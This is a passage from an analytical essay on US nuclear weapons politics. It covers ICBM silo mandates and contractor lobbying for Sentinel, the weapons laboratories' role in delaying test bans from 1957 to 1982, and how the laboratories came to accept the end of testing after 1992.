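Congress has since required the Air Force to deploy at least 400 missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*, the latest defence act makes this minimum permanent and requires 150 silos at each of the three bases. Supporters can give a military reason for having 450 silos, even if 50 are empty, since an attacker would have to target them all. A military reason for requiring by law that the three bases have equal shares is much harder to find, so the domestic explanation seems to me hard to avoid.

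By the time of the Pentagon's 2024 review, Congress had required at least 400 missiles for years. The Pentagon examined whether anything cheaper could meet the existing military requirements. Representative John Garamendi, a critic of Sentinel, complained that it never considered whether the country needed its land-based missiles at current levels. So the finding that there was no cheaper alternative is weaker evidence of need than it sounds.

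Senators from the missile states cite both deterrence and local spending when they describe the program. John Hoeven of North Dakota told an official that it was needed "to deter our enemies now and well into the future", according to his office's *Hoeven Meets with DOW Under Secretary Duffey to Advance Sentinel, Nuclear Modernization*, which then lists the money he had secured. His office's *Hoeven Reviews Minot Missions with Air Force Secretary* includes $108 million for a security complex and $124 million for a vehicle workshop at Minot Air Force Base. Neither statement shows which reason came first.

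In the short run, jobs at the bases depend on having missiles, not on Sentinel, and the Air Force may have to operate the Minuteman III until 2050 anyway. Canceling Sentinel would eliminate development and construction work. Northrop Grumman claimed in 2019 that development would create about 10,000 jobs nationally, while Utah's government has claimed up to 2,250 in that state over 20 years. *Inside the ICBM Lobby*, a critical Quincy Institute brief by the analyst William Hartung, says that nobody has documented the Utah figure and that the state and the company have kept their subsidy agreement secret.

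### What the lobbying money can tell us

According to Hartung's brief, Northrop Grumman and its ten largest Sentinel subcontractors gave $87 million to congressional candidates and spent $226 million on lobbying over four election cycles, beginning in 2018. They employed 275 lobbyists, most of whom had worked in government.

These sums do not measure lobbying for Sentinel. The Hill's *Defense contractors tied to Sentinel nuclear missile program increase spending on Congress* notes that the companies hold hundreds of other government contracts and that the brief did not separate the spending by program. The official filings would have made that hard. Northrop Grumman reported $3.62 million of lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, according to Legis1's *Northrop Grumman Corp Doubles Down with $3.6M Lobbying Push in Q1 2025*, and $1.37 million in the second, according to Quiver Quantitative.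 The second filing lists entire defense bills, space programs, microelectronics and radio spectrum among its issues, so it doesn't show how much of the $1.37 million concerned a missile.

On the brief's figures, the companies gave according to members' power over budgets rather than whether they had missiles at home, perhaps because the missile-state senators needed no persuading. The coalition senators received just over $443,000, of which $184,000 went to Jon Tester of Montana, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on defence spending. (Responsible Statecraft has since given the coalition's total as more than $3 million, and I would treat both totals with caution.) Mark Kelly of Arizona, who is outside the coalition, received $259,000, and Mike Turner of Ohio, in the House, received over $305,000. Kelly and Turner both sat on subcommittees that oversee nuclear forces.

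Donations may also go to members of Congress who already support weapons programs instead of winning new support, and the voting studies give some reason to expect this. A company that gives money to a lifelong hawk probably hopes to keep him in office and get his attention, which is a kind of influence even if it changes none of his votes.

Sentinel's supporters have a substantial strategic case. Minuteman III was intended to serve for ten years and has been in service for more than fifty, according to GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025). Land-based missiles are the quickest part of the force to respond, and they would provide a backup if a future discovery made submarines easier to find. General David Allvin, the Air Force chief of staff, said in 2024 that the country now faced two major nuclear powers. Opponents answer that submarines are already invulnerable enough, and that missiles in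 known locations pressure a president to launch on a warning that may be false. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced a false warning of a massive Soviet attack.

I think the lobby better explains why Congress has made it so difficult to consider having fewer missiles than why the Air Force wants a new one. The old missile is wearing out, which is reason enough to replace it if the country is going to keep missiles in silos.

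### Contractors, laboratories and test bans

Missile companies had much less reason to oppose a test ban than to oppose a cut in missiles. A test ban does not stop a government from buying missiles, and the Minuteman force kept growing after the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. A complete ban could have reduced demand for new missiles by making new warheads harder to design, but that was a more distant threat to the companies' income. As with the 1974 treaty, accounts of the test-ban disputes mostly name the military and the laboratories as the opponents. Companies may have lobbied quietly, but I would not count them among the main opponents without direct evidence.

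The distinction between companies and laboratories is not entirely clear, because the government owns the weapons laboratories but pays outside organisations to run them. The University of California managed Los Alamos from 1943 and Livermore from 1952. A subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T managed Sandia from 1949 without a fee. Martin Marietta, an arms manufacturer, took over Sandia in 1993, and its successor, Lockheed Martin, ran the laboratory until Honeywell replaced it in 2017. Both Lockheed Martin and Honeywell are on Hartung's list of Sentinel contractors.

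The larger change began when the Energy Department, after security lapses and a purchasing scandal at Los Alamos, opened the laboratory's management contract to competition for the first time. The winner, which took over in June 2006, was a private company formed by the University of California with three commercial firms, led by the engineering company Bechtel. A similar partnership took over Livermore in October 2007. The university had earned less than $10 million a year for running Los Alamos, while the new company could earn more than $70 million if it performed well. In 2018 the Los Alamos contract passed to a partnership of non-profit organisations.

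The laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore began campaigning against a test ban decades before 2006. Until then, the scientists who argued for continued testing worked for a university that earned little from the contract, so a financial incentive for the managers cannot explain the laboratories' opposition.

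## Did the weapons laboratories block a test ban between 1957 and 1982?

The scientists and managers at Los Alamos and Livermore had no profit motive, but they had a lot to lose from a test ban. Some of them argued against a ban at the White House in 1957 and again in 1978. Studies of how to hide a nuclear test also complicated the talks that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The laboratories helped delay and weaken a complete ban, though they probably could not have stopped one alone.

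DeWitt (1983), a physicist who had worked at Livermore for 26 years, made the fullest accusation against the laboratories. *Debate on a comprehensive* called them an active lobby and rejected their claim that they simply gave policymakers the scientific truth.

### What a ban would have cost

A ban threatened the business of designing new warheads. In testimony that DeWitt quotes, Major General William Hoover, who directed military applications at the Energy Department, asked a friendly House subcommittee to think of itself as the board of directors of "a corporation, if you will". The corporation had about 35,000 employees in its plants, test site and laboratories, and a "product line" that included nine mainly strategic warheads. Hoover was joking, as DeWitt acknowledges, but he was also asking for more underground tests and about 15 percent more people in research and development than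 a couple of years earlier.

DeWitt adds that Livermore alone had more than 7,000 employees and a proposed budget of $584 million for fiscal 1984. These figures overstate what a ban would have cost, because Livermore also did other research and the plants could have gone on remanufacturing old warheads. The government might also have paid the laboratories to do other work. In 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance suggested a "vigorous" program of computer simulation and quality checks in place of small nuclear experiments, according to Burr.

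Under a test ban, the laboratories would have found skilled people harder to replace than money. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, the official Livermore case for testing, estimated that weapons designers could lose their judgement within three to five years without tests, and said this had happened during the 1958–1961 moratorium. Fetter (1992), in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, also lists maintaining scientists' skills among the reasons people gave for testing.

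Tests also showed designers whether they were right. Miller and colleagues pointed out that only a nuclear test provides data on how a whole warhead performs. DeWitt's opponent in the same magazine debate argued that others would lose confidence in the designers' judgement if no test ever checked it.

These losses are hard to sort into private and public ones. A bomber company's profits are separate from the country's safety, but a laboratory's main asset was the skill of its weapons designers, which the country also needed for as long as it kept nuclear weapons.

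### The clean bomb, 1957

On 24 June 1957 Eisenhower received Ernest Lawrence, Edward Teller and Mark Mills. Lawrence ran the Berkeley laboratory that had set up Livermore, where Teller and Mills worked. In DeWitt's account, Teller and Lawrence told the president that the Soviets could cheat on a ban by testing secretly. They also said that American tests had to continue so that scientists could develop "clean" bombs with little or no radioactive fallout, which they expected to have within seven years. They were thus proposing more tests as the solution to fallout, and fear of fallout was the strongest popular argument for a ban.

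Two days later, Eisenhower publicly predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, although Teller and Lawrence had told reporters only that weapons could be 96 percent clean. The historian Gregg Herken gives these details in the *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* of Brotherhood of the Bomb. He adds that Eisenhower suggested sharing the technology with "the other fellow", and that Teller then asked an aide to tell the president this was a bad idea. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who had also listened to the scientists, wrote to Eisenhower urging him not to reverse his position on a test ban.

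People closer to the work were less hopeful about clean bombs. Herbert York, then Livermore's director, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as an ordinary hydrogen bomb. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, warned that making bombs cleaner would make them less powerful. Even a perfectly clean bomb would have made the earth, air and water around it radioactive. Meanwhile, Livermore was working on a light missile warhead that would produce far more fallout than earlier weapons. The armed forces do not seem to have been very interested in clean bombs. In July 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons program, agreed to renew its efforts to persuade the Defense Department to ask for more of them.

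The scientists' visit did not influence Eisenhower for long. The commission's chairman, Strauss (1957), recorded in *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* that Eisenhower approved Hardtack, the following year's test series, on 9 August 1957. But by the spring of 1958 Eisenhower was listening to a new committee of science advisers under James Killian, which thought that a halt to testing would preserve for a few years an American technical lead that would otherwise disappear. Eisenhower supported technical talks with the Soviets on detecting tests, and American testing stopped that autumn.

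The agencies that wanted to test had more influence on the timing. Killian's committee concluded that a halt before the Hardtack test series was not feasible because the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon would never approve it. Teller was still worried, and after Mills died in the spring of 1958, he asked Mills's widow to write to Eisenhower in support of the series. According to Herken, Teller's concern was to test the W47, the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. The W47 mattered to Livermore's future, but it was also central to the least vulnerable part of the American nuclear force.

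Lawrence, however, joined the American delegation at the Geneva talks that summer. The physicist Hans Bethe, who favoured a ban, later said that Lawrence had "surprised us" by his willingness to accept one. Teller and Lawrence may well have believed in the clean bomb, but their promise was unsound. The United States still had no such weapon when DeWitt wrote 26 years later.

### Hiding a test in a hole, 1958–1963

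To verify a ban on underground tests, each side had to tell the seismic waves of explosions from those of earthquakes. Weapons scientists pointed out a possible way to cheat, called decoupling. An explosion in solid rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong wave. In a large underground cavity, the hot gas has room to expand, so it pushes on the walls less violently. The resulting wave resembles that of a much smaller explosion, so distant instruments may miss it, or analysts may mistake it for a minor earthquake.

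The argument was about how much an explosion could shrink. DeWitt gives the main estimates.

| Who made the estimate | What a cheater could do |
| --- | --- |
| A study from the weapons laboratories, during the early test-ban talks | Make a 300-kiloton explosion look like 1 kiloton |
| Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden, seismologists outside the laboratories, 1982 | Hide at most 2 or 3 kilotons from 15 monitoring stations inside the Soviet Union |
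| Milo Nordyke, head of treaty verification work at Livermore, 1983 | Make a 10-kiloton explosion look like 0.2 kilotons |

DeWitt writes in one passage that Teller gave Eisenhower the 300-kiloton figure in 1957. In another, he links the cavity studies to the negotiations that began in 1958, and the later date seems more likely.

The first estimate implied that a cavity could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 300. Nordyke later claimed a factor of 50, so the early figure was about six times too high even by the laboratories' later standards. But the basic idea was right, because a factor of 50 would still matter a great deal for verifying a complete ban. Seismologists also knew little about detecting underground explosions at the time of the early studies, so negotiators could not easily dismiss a worrying calculation.

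The cavity studies made inspections seem more necessary, which mattered because inspections were where the talks failed. ACDA's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (1968), a history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, describes the gap in 1963. The United States asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow offered two or three, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. DeWitt's summary is that the laboratories "prevailed", but other causes were important too:

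- The United States would probably have asked for inspections even without the cavity studies, since it was hard to tell small explosions from earthquakes anyway.
- The Soviet Union was unwilling for many years to allow monitoring stations on its territory. *Low Threshold Test Ban* (1987) dates its agreement in principle to the Carter years.
- A ban on atmospheric tests dealt with fallout, which was what worried the public most. Eisenhower was already moving in this direction late in his presidency. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he cites strontium-90 contamination and says he is coming to think that a treaty should leave out underground tests.

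The years after 1963 provide better evidence of what the weapons establishment wanted. In 1966 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed banning only underground tests above a certain seismic magnitude. Such a limit largely removes the objection about cheating, because it allows the tests that instruments might miss. The Atomic Energy Commission still opposed it, arguing that it would "impose serious inhibitions" on underground testing, as Burr reports. The Pentagon had military reasons to agree, since it wanted tests for the new multiple-warhead missiles, and neither objection was about verification.

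### The directors and President Carter, 1978

Jimmy Carter wanted a complete test ban when he took office in January 1977. By the end of that year, American, Soviet and British negotiators had agreed on 90 to 95 percent of the text, according to *Comprehensive Contradiction* (Leonard, 2012), a history thesis that draws on Carter's papers. In the summer of 1978, the energy secretary, James Schlesinger, took Harold Agnew, director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, director of Livermore, to see the president.

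Agnew claimed in a 1981 interview that this visit stopped the treaty. "We influenced Carter with facts," he said, adding that Carter therefore did not introduce a treaty he had been planning. DeWitt largely accepts this account and writes that progress stopped after the visit. The declassified papers support only part of Agnew's claim.

Other officials opposed the treaty long before the directors saw Carter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) records that by March 1977 the Chiefs had told the defense secretary that a complete ban was not in the country's interest, partly because of its potential effect on military capabilities.

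Carter also made his first large concession before the summer. On 2 May 1978 his advisers discussed a British proposal for a fixed-length ban instead of an indefinite one. Britain's foreign secretary was worried about maintaining British warheads. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee*, everyone at the meeting except the Joint Chiefs could support a limited-length treaty. Carter chose a five-year term that month.

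The laboratories had influenced this debate in writing and through other people. General David Jones, speaking for the Joint Chiefs on 2 May, objected that verification might be inadequate and that the laboratory directors could not guarantee the warheads without tests. On warhead reliability, then, the chiefs were relying on the directors' opinion rather than offering an independent one. Jones acknowledged that the directors had been commenting on an indefinite ban, and the National Security Council staff agreed to ask them about a shorter one. Agnew and Batzel replied on 5 May, probably before either had seen Carter, since DeWitt places their meeting with him in the summer.

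Energy and Defense officials then worked on the terms. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wanted the government to plan on resuming tests after the treaty expired, because this would help keep laboratory staff and make the treaty easier to accept in Congress. It would also require those who wanted to extend the ban to make the case for it. At a meeting on 12 June, David Aaron of the National Security Council staff said that Carter had already ruled out tests in the kiloton range. Schlesinger replied that the choice between a three-year and a five-year treaty would then matter most for keeping the laboratories' abilities, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*.

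Burr writes that the directors, Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs complained that Carter had left them out of the decision on a five-year term. Their complaints led to a proposal for a shorter, three-year treaty that would also allow small nuclear experiments. The directors' visit may have contributed to this change, but the papers that would explain it are not available.

In July Schlesinger (1978) passed on the directors' latest comments in *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger*. He wrote that it would be hard to "motivate good people to stay" even for three years, but he expected the loss of safety and reliability to be limited and put the probability of a defect in critical weapons at "low". In September Batzel made the much more alarming statement that the credibility of the American deterrent "cannot be assured for long without nuclear testing". Both statements can be true,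 since Schlesinger was discussing a three-year treaty and Batzel was not.

Carter kept pursuing the treaty after seeing the directors. In September 1978 he told his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that he was inclined "to go ahead with a 3-year treaty" and conclude it at the same time as SALT II, the treaty on long-range missiles and bombers. Vance reported that the Soviets were moving towards American positions on monitoring stations and inspections. The talks continued, and the State Department's list of documents, *Comprehensive Test Ban; Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, includes telegrams from the American mission in Geneva in 1979 and 1980.

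The Senate was a greater obstacle by then. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 could defeat one, and SALT II needed many of the same votes as the test ban. Schlesinger warned of a "confrontation" with Congress in which opponents would use criticism from the Joint Chiefs and the laboratory directors. He and Brown both thought the test ban might damage SALT II, which they considered much more important. Burr doesn't estimate how many senators would have voted against either treaty, so the danger is hard to judge. The historian Olav Njolstad, whose work Leonard summarises, found that Carter decided that summer to put off finishing the test ban until the Senate had ratified SALT II. This does not fully agree with Carter's September note, but in both accounts the decision depended on SALT II.

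The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the remaining hopes for a complete test ban. SALT II was never ratified, and on 19 July 1982 President Reagan announced that the United States would not resume negotiations on a ban.

The laboratories probably did the treaty the most damage by delaying it. The Soviets had accepted an indefinite ban by the spring of 1978, and Carter's changes made them reconsider while relations were still fairly good. But the laboratory directors were only one reason for those changes, and the Senate would have heard their objections even if the negotiations had gone faster.

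### Could old warheads be trusted?

In 1978 the directors mainly argued that the warheads might stop working. Joseph Landauer, an arms control official at Livermore, made this argument in a 1980 report that DeWitt quotes. He expected all warheads to need replacement or remanufacture within a few decades, and he thought nobody could guarantee exact replacement materials or prevent small changes in manufacturing. He also suspected that Soviet warheads, which were generally heavier, might last longer. If so, a ban would gradually weaken the American arsenal more than the Soviet one.

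In August 1978 three scientists from Los Alamos wrote to Carter to disagree. They were Norris Bradbury, who had directed the laboratory until 1970; Carson Mark, who had headed its theoretical division for 26 years; and Richard Garwin, a consultant there since 1950. They said the country could keep its existing weapons working without nuclear tests, provided that nobody tried to improve them. Technicians regularly inspected weapons taken from the stockpile, and the three wrote that it was "rare to the point of non-existence" for a problem found this way to need a nuclear test to resolve it.

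Their condition was important because they were defending a stockpile that stayed the same, whereas the laboratories and the armed forces expected to keep modernising it.

In 1987 Representative Les Aspin and five colleagues asked Livermore to let one of its own physicists, Ray Kidder, study whether past problems showed a need for tests. Kidder had asked a University of California advisory committee to look into the question in 1982, but the university had refused. Batzel agreed to Aspin's request, but he also had George Miller and his colleagues write a separate report. Livermore gave Congress both studies in the same month, and they reached opposite conclusions.

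Miller and colleagues reported that one-third of the weapon designs deployed since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after entering service. In three-quarters of those cases, a test had revealed the problem. They acknowledged that engineers had fixed most stockpile problems without a test, but attributed this to the engineers' experience with testing.

Kidder reviewed the 14 troubled designs that defenders of testing usually cited, and in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987) he concluded that they had "little if any relevance" to the weapons of 1987. He thought that remanufactured warheads would be reliable without test explosions, and recommended a funded program to prepare for a ban. In an earlier paper, *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, he had argued that three of the older warheads, including the W47 that Teller had been anxious to test in 1958, had been tested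 too little before entering service. If Kidder was right, the remedy was to test new warheads properly from the start, and the old failures were a poor guide to whether well-tested warheads would deteriorate.

Miller and colleagues answered that there is no such thing as a "thoroughly tested" weapon, because nobody can afford to test every condition. They also cited two recent examples, the warheads for the Poseidon submarine missile and the ground-launched cruise missile. Both had exploded with less force than experienced designers predicted, and nobody could explain why.

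This was the laboratories' best evidence, because it came from modern weapons and the designers had nothing to gain from admitting they could not explain it. But a warhead that falls somewhat short of its predicted yield can still destroy a city. The shortfall would matter more to officers planning to attack hardened missile silos. How reliable the weapons needed to be therefore depended on what the country wanted them to do, and physicists had no special authority on that question.

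Despite their different conclusions, both sides thought that experienced people could look after the stockpile for a while, and both wanted the government to prepare in advance. They disagreed mainly over whether good records, careful manufacture and experiments without nuclear explosions could replace experience once it was gone. Nobody could settle that question until the United States stopped testing in 1992.

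### Interest and belief

The weapons scientists kept changing their reasons for continuing tests, much as the Pentagon had changed its reasons for Minuteman. They promised clean bombs in 1957, warned of Soviet cheating during the negotiations that followed, and stressed reliability in 1978. By 1982 Teller was promoting a laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, to shoot down Soviet missiles. He and a Livermore colleague reportedly asked Reagan for $200 million a year for this and related weapons. DeWitt feared that such a program would rule out a test ban for decades.

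The laboratories opposed a test ban through many changes of argument, which suggests self-interest. But their circumstances had also changed. Few people had reason to worry about ageing warheads in 1957, when most were new, whereas by 1980, as Landauer pointed out, many were approaching retirement.

Proposals for a low limit on test yields are a better way to separate the motives. At the meeting of 2 May 1978, the Joint Chiefs and the Energy Department said that tests of three to five kilotons would be enough to solve reliability problems. *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible* (Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel, 1987) proposed a treaty that would have allowed unlimited tests below one kiloton at a special site, and an average of one test a year of up to 15 kilotons to check reliability. Miller, Brown and Nordyke, all from Livermore, opposed any reduction in the existing 150-kiloton limit.

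One test a year may have been too few, and in 1978 the alternative had been no tests at all. But reliability alone can't explain the defence of a limit at least thirty times higher than officials had said reliability required. Livermore's leaders were open about their other reasons. Miller and colleagues told Congress that tests were also needed to develop new warheads, check whether military equipment would survive a nuclear attack, and keep up with possible Soviet inventions. The American Physical Society has since noted that few past tests were explicitly checks on stockpiled weapons and that most served new designs and the study of weapons effects.

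The Defense Department was partly responsible for the laboratories' fragile designs. DeWitt asked why the government had let scientists produce warheads so delicate that they seemed to rule out a test ban, when a ban had been official policy for 20 years. According to Miller and colleagues, the department ranked its requirements for each new warhead, with safety first, size and weight second, and reliability in operation fourth. It did not add durability and ease of reproduction until 1982, and it gave them no fixed priority. Designers who had to fit several warheads on one missile had little reason to choose a heavier, more durable design, although the laboratories also had little reason to object to the requirements.

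There is good evidence that many weapons scientists were sincere. In 1982 officials in Washington told the columnist Jack Anderson that the Soviets had repeatedly broken the 150-kiloton limit. The story would have helped the laboratories, but Michael May, a senior figure at Livermore, wrote that classified studies had found no evidence of violations. DeWitt, a critic of the laboratories' leadership, thought his colleagues were honest and did not believe the story.

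People's views also tended to change when their jobs did, though not always. York left Livermore in 1958 for a post in Washington and later negotiated the test ban for Carter. Eight years after he stopped directing Los Alamos, Bradbury told Carter that the stockpile could do without tests. But Agnew, who had also left Los Alamos by the time of his 1981 interview, was still proud of having opposed the treaty. DeWitt and Kidder criticised the official view while they still worked at Livermore.

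## Why did the laboratories accept an end to testing after 1992?

The United States conducted its last nuclear test in Nevada on 23 September 1992. In October President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed a spending bill that suspended testing for nine months. The laboratories still wanted more tests the following spring, but by 1995 they were cooperating with President Bill Clinton, who wanted to ban every nuclear explosion, however small.

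Much of what is known about the change comes from *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) by the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, a participant who opposed testing and wrote a quarter of a century after the events.

### Congress stops the tests

Congress acted after Moscow had stopped testing. Mikhail Gorbachev paused Soviet testing from August 1985 through 1986, but the Reagan administration did not follow. In February 1989 an underground test in Kazakhstan leaked radiation, and public anger there shut down the main Soviet test site. The last Soviet test took place in the Arctic in October 1990. A year later Gorbachev announced a new pause, which Boris Yeltsin extended while asking Washington to pause too.

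Three senators sponsored the American response. Mark Hatfield was a liberal Republican who had visited Hiroshima as a naval officer a month after the bombing. James Exon was a moderate Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and George Mitchell was the Democratic majority leader. Their amendment required a complete halt by 30 September 1996 if other countries had stopped by then. Until that date it allowed up to 15 tests, three of which Britain could use. Safety tests were allowed only for adding a specific safety feature to an existing warhead. For a reliability test, the president had to certify to Congress that it was vital to national security.

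The Soviet testing pause of 1985 did not lead the United States to stop testing, but the pause of 1991 did, so foreign restraint was probably not enough by itself. By 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Democrats controlled both houses of Congress.

### Fifteen tests and an offer

In the spring of 1993 the laboratories asked Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's new energy secretary, to approve 15 tests, the legal maximum. Livermore and Los Alamos wanted six each, and Britain would have the other three. O'Leary astonished her staff by saying that she needed to learn more first, and she met with the laboratories and a few outsiders.

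George Miller, who had written Livermore's 1987 case for testing, presented the proposals with his counterpart from Los Alamos. Their purposes included testing each type of warhead in the stockpile, making warheads easier to manufacture, filling gaps in basic physics, and studying devices that new nuclear states might build.

Little of this met the law's conditions. The only new safety feature was a high explosive for submarine warheads that would be less likely to go off in an accident and scatter plutonium. The Navy had already refused it because it would make the warheads heavier and shorten the missiles' range. Von Hippel saw no sign that the laboratories had a specific worry about any weapon's reliability. He and Ray Kidder, who had contradicted Miller in 1987 and had since retired from Livermore, told O'Leary that they doubted the technical case for testing.

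The laboratories had asked for every test that Congress allowed, for purposes that mostly did not meet its conditions. This looks more like an attempt to use all the permitted tests than to fix specific faults, though they could reasonably reply that anyone about to give up testing forever should check everything once more.

Two of the outsiders had political reasons to support testing. The Stanford physicist Sidney Drell thought the administration would need the directors' support to get a treaty through the Senate, and would have to allow the tests to win it. James Schlesinger, who had taken the directors to see Carter in 1978, wanted Britain to be able to test and thought the United States might as well test too. Workers had already drilled a 1,600-foot hole for a British warhead.

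O'Leary was still not convinced. Von Hippel recalled that Al Narath, the director of Sandia, then told her in effect that the laboratories could accept her view if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing.

This is the most direct evidence that the government bought the laboratories' consent, but it is weak because it rests on one man's memory of a remark. Narath also ran Sandia, which had the least to lose of the laboratories because it does not design the nuclear parts of warheads. The request has an innocent explanation too, since a scientist who believed that other experiments could replace nuclear tests would also have asked for money to do them.

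### What the laboratories received

O'Leary told the National Security Council that the country did not need to test for safety or reliability. Von Hippel heard that the defense secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all disagreed with her. Clinton sided with her and announced on 3 July 1993 that the arsenal was safe and reliable. He conceded that more tests would bring some improvements, but thought they would lead other countries to test and would weaken efforts against proliferation.

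When von Hippel joined the White House science office that September, he found a member of the council's staff holding the budget office to at least $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons program. The laboratories would have great freedom in spending it. The three laboratory directors each named the investments they would need in order to support a test ban.

| Laboratory | New facility | Purpose |
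| --- | --- | --- |
| Livermore | National Ignition Facility, $3.5 billion | Compress pellets of frozen fusion fuel with 192 lasers |
| Los Alamos | Dual Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility | Film test implosions with X-rays from two angles |
| Sandia | Microsystems Science and Applications complex | Develop very small components for warheads |

These facilities belong to stockpile stewardship, the program for maintaining warheads without nuclear tests. In a modern warhead, chemical explosives crush a hollow shell of plutonium until a chain reaction starts, and the energy from this first stage sets off a second. A full test showed whether the whole sequence worked, while stewardship scientists study its parts separately. Technicians check weapons from the stockpile for decay. Physicists crush plutonium in subcritical experiments, which don't produce a self-sustaining chain reaction,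 and use lasers to study fusion. Supercomputers simulate the explosion, and scientists compare the results with these experiments and with records of past tests.

Engineers have also widened the margin against failure by injecting more fusion gas into the plutonium shell, which helps the first stage to burn. Reviewers decide each year whether each type of warhead is still safe and reliable. They have to rely on indirect evidence because nobody can check a simulation of a forty-year-old warhead by exploding one.

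### Zero yield, with a way out

On 11 August 1995 Clinton announced that the United States would seek a "zero-yield" treaty, which would rule out even the small nuclear experiments that officials had wanted to allow in 1978. Like Kennedy in 1963, he attached safeguards. The government would fund stewardship, keep modern laboratories that could attract good scientists, maintain the ability to resume testing, and improve its monitoring and intelligence. If the energy and defense secretaries could no longer certify a type of weapon they considered critical to deterrence, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test. The laboratory directors would advise the secretaries on this every year, which gave their doubts a formal place in the procedure for leaving the treaty.

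On 25 September 1995, Clinton promised to keep all three laboratories, although some officials had thought Livermore redundant after the Cold War. *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (1995), a report by the American Institute of Physics, quotes Energy Secretary O'Leary as saying that the Pentagon was "not comfortable" without reviewers independent of Los Alamos, and that Livermore would provide them. That is a sensible reason for a second laboratory, but the administration's review also cited a University of California panel that wanted to keep all three for about ten years. The university managed two of them.

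The weapons budget fell from the end of the Cold War until 1995. According to von Hippel, spending by 2019 was well above Cold War levels even after adjusting for inflation, although the number of operational weapons had dropped by about 80 percent. Thirty years at the promised minimum would come to $108 billion, and the actual total must be considerably higher.

The administration requested a record $32.8 billion for fiscal 2027 for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that now runs the weapons program, according to Legis1 (2026). At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 13 May, Senator Deb Fischer put the NNSA's share of a $54 billion request at 65 percent, or about $35 billion (*To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy*, 2026). Both figures include non-weapons work, such as reactors for the Navy.

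Most of this money was not paid to win the laboratories' consent. The United States would have had to maintain its warheads anyway, and it is now rebuilding the factories that make their plutonium cores. Von Hippel attributes some of the growth in spending to poor management at the NNSA, and perhaps some to the for-profit companies that now help to run the laboratories.

### Was the consent bought?

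Congress imposed the moratorium before anyone had offered the laboratories anything, and Clinton extended it against the advice of his most senior national security officials, so money for the laboratories cannot explain it. The directors could have appealed to officials above O'Leary, but the president and large majorities in Congress wanted a ban. The directors were choosing between a halt with generous funding and a halt without it, so accepting the money does not show that they had changed their minds about tests.

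The administration still needed the laboratories to vouch for the warheads. A president can stop tests by order, but he cannot easily persuade the Senate that the warheads will keep working if their designers say otherwise. This explains why the administration was so generous to the laboratories even though they had already lost the argument over testing.

The end of the Cold War makes it harder to separate the laboratories' interests from their judgement, because it changed their prospects and the foreign threat at the same time. It also removed much of the reason for testing, since the United States largely stopped designing new warheads. The 1993 meeting is a better comparison because the Russian threat did not change during it. By the end, according to von Hippel, the laboratories' position had become negotiable.

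Foreign tests did not lead the United States to resume testing either. China tested on 5 October 1993, the first of eight explosions before its last in July 1996, and France carried out six in 1995 and 1996. Clinton had warned that he would direct the Energy Department to prepare for tests if another country broke the moratorium, but the United States, Russia and Britain did not test. Von Hippel, by then in the White House, had argued in a memo that American tests would lead Russia and Britain to test too and endanger the effort to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent.

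Better science explains the 1993 decision less well than it explains what came later. The administration's 1995 review cited the argument that the scientific basis for doing without tests was "not yet well developed". The laboratories continued to argue that their highly refined warheads had too little margin, and they pursued a sturdier replacement until 2008. By then most people in the weapons establishment had concluded that the existing designs were well enough understood. The laboratories therefore agreed to stop testing before they could know that the substitute would work, and experiments funded by the settlement later showed that it did.

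The charge of bribery is therefore too simple. The payment may have bought the directors' cooperation in the 1990s and also given them honest technical reasons to continue cooperating.

### The Senate vote of 1999

The directors' support was limited, as their testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 7 October 1999 showed. John Browne of Los Alamos and Bruce Tarter of Livermore thought that stewardship had a good chance of success if Congress gave it full, sustained funding, but they could not guarantee that it would work. Browne complained that budget shortfalls were reducing his confidence. Paul Robinson, who had succeeded Narath at Sandia, was the most doubtful and told the senators that giving up tests meant living with uncertainty.

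Browne's complaint fits both explanations of the laboratories' behaviour. A director bargaining for money would link his confidence to his budget, but so would an honest one, because that confidence depends on experiments that cost money.

On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Fifty of the 54 Republicans and one independent voted against it. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority, so 19 more senators would have had to vote for the treaty. Drell had been right that the directors' opinion would matter, but the directors alone probably could not have changed that many minds. Senator Jon Kyl had secretly collected promises from fellow Republicans to vote no, and the majority leader, Trent Lott, left little time for hearings. Opponents also doubted that anyone could verify the treaty or that it would do much against proliferation.

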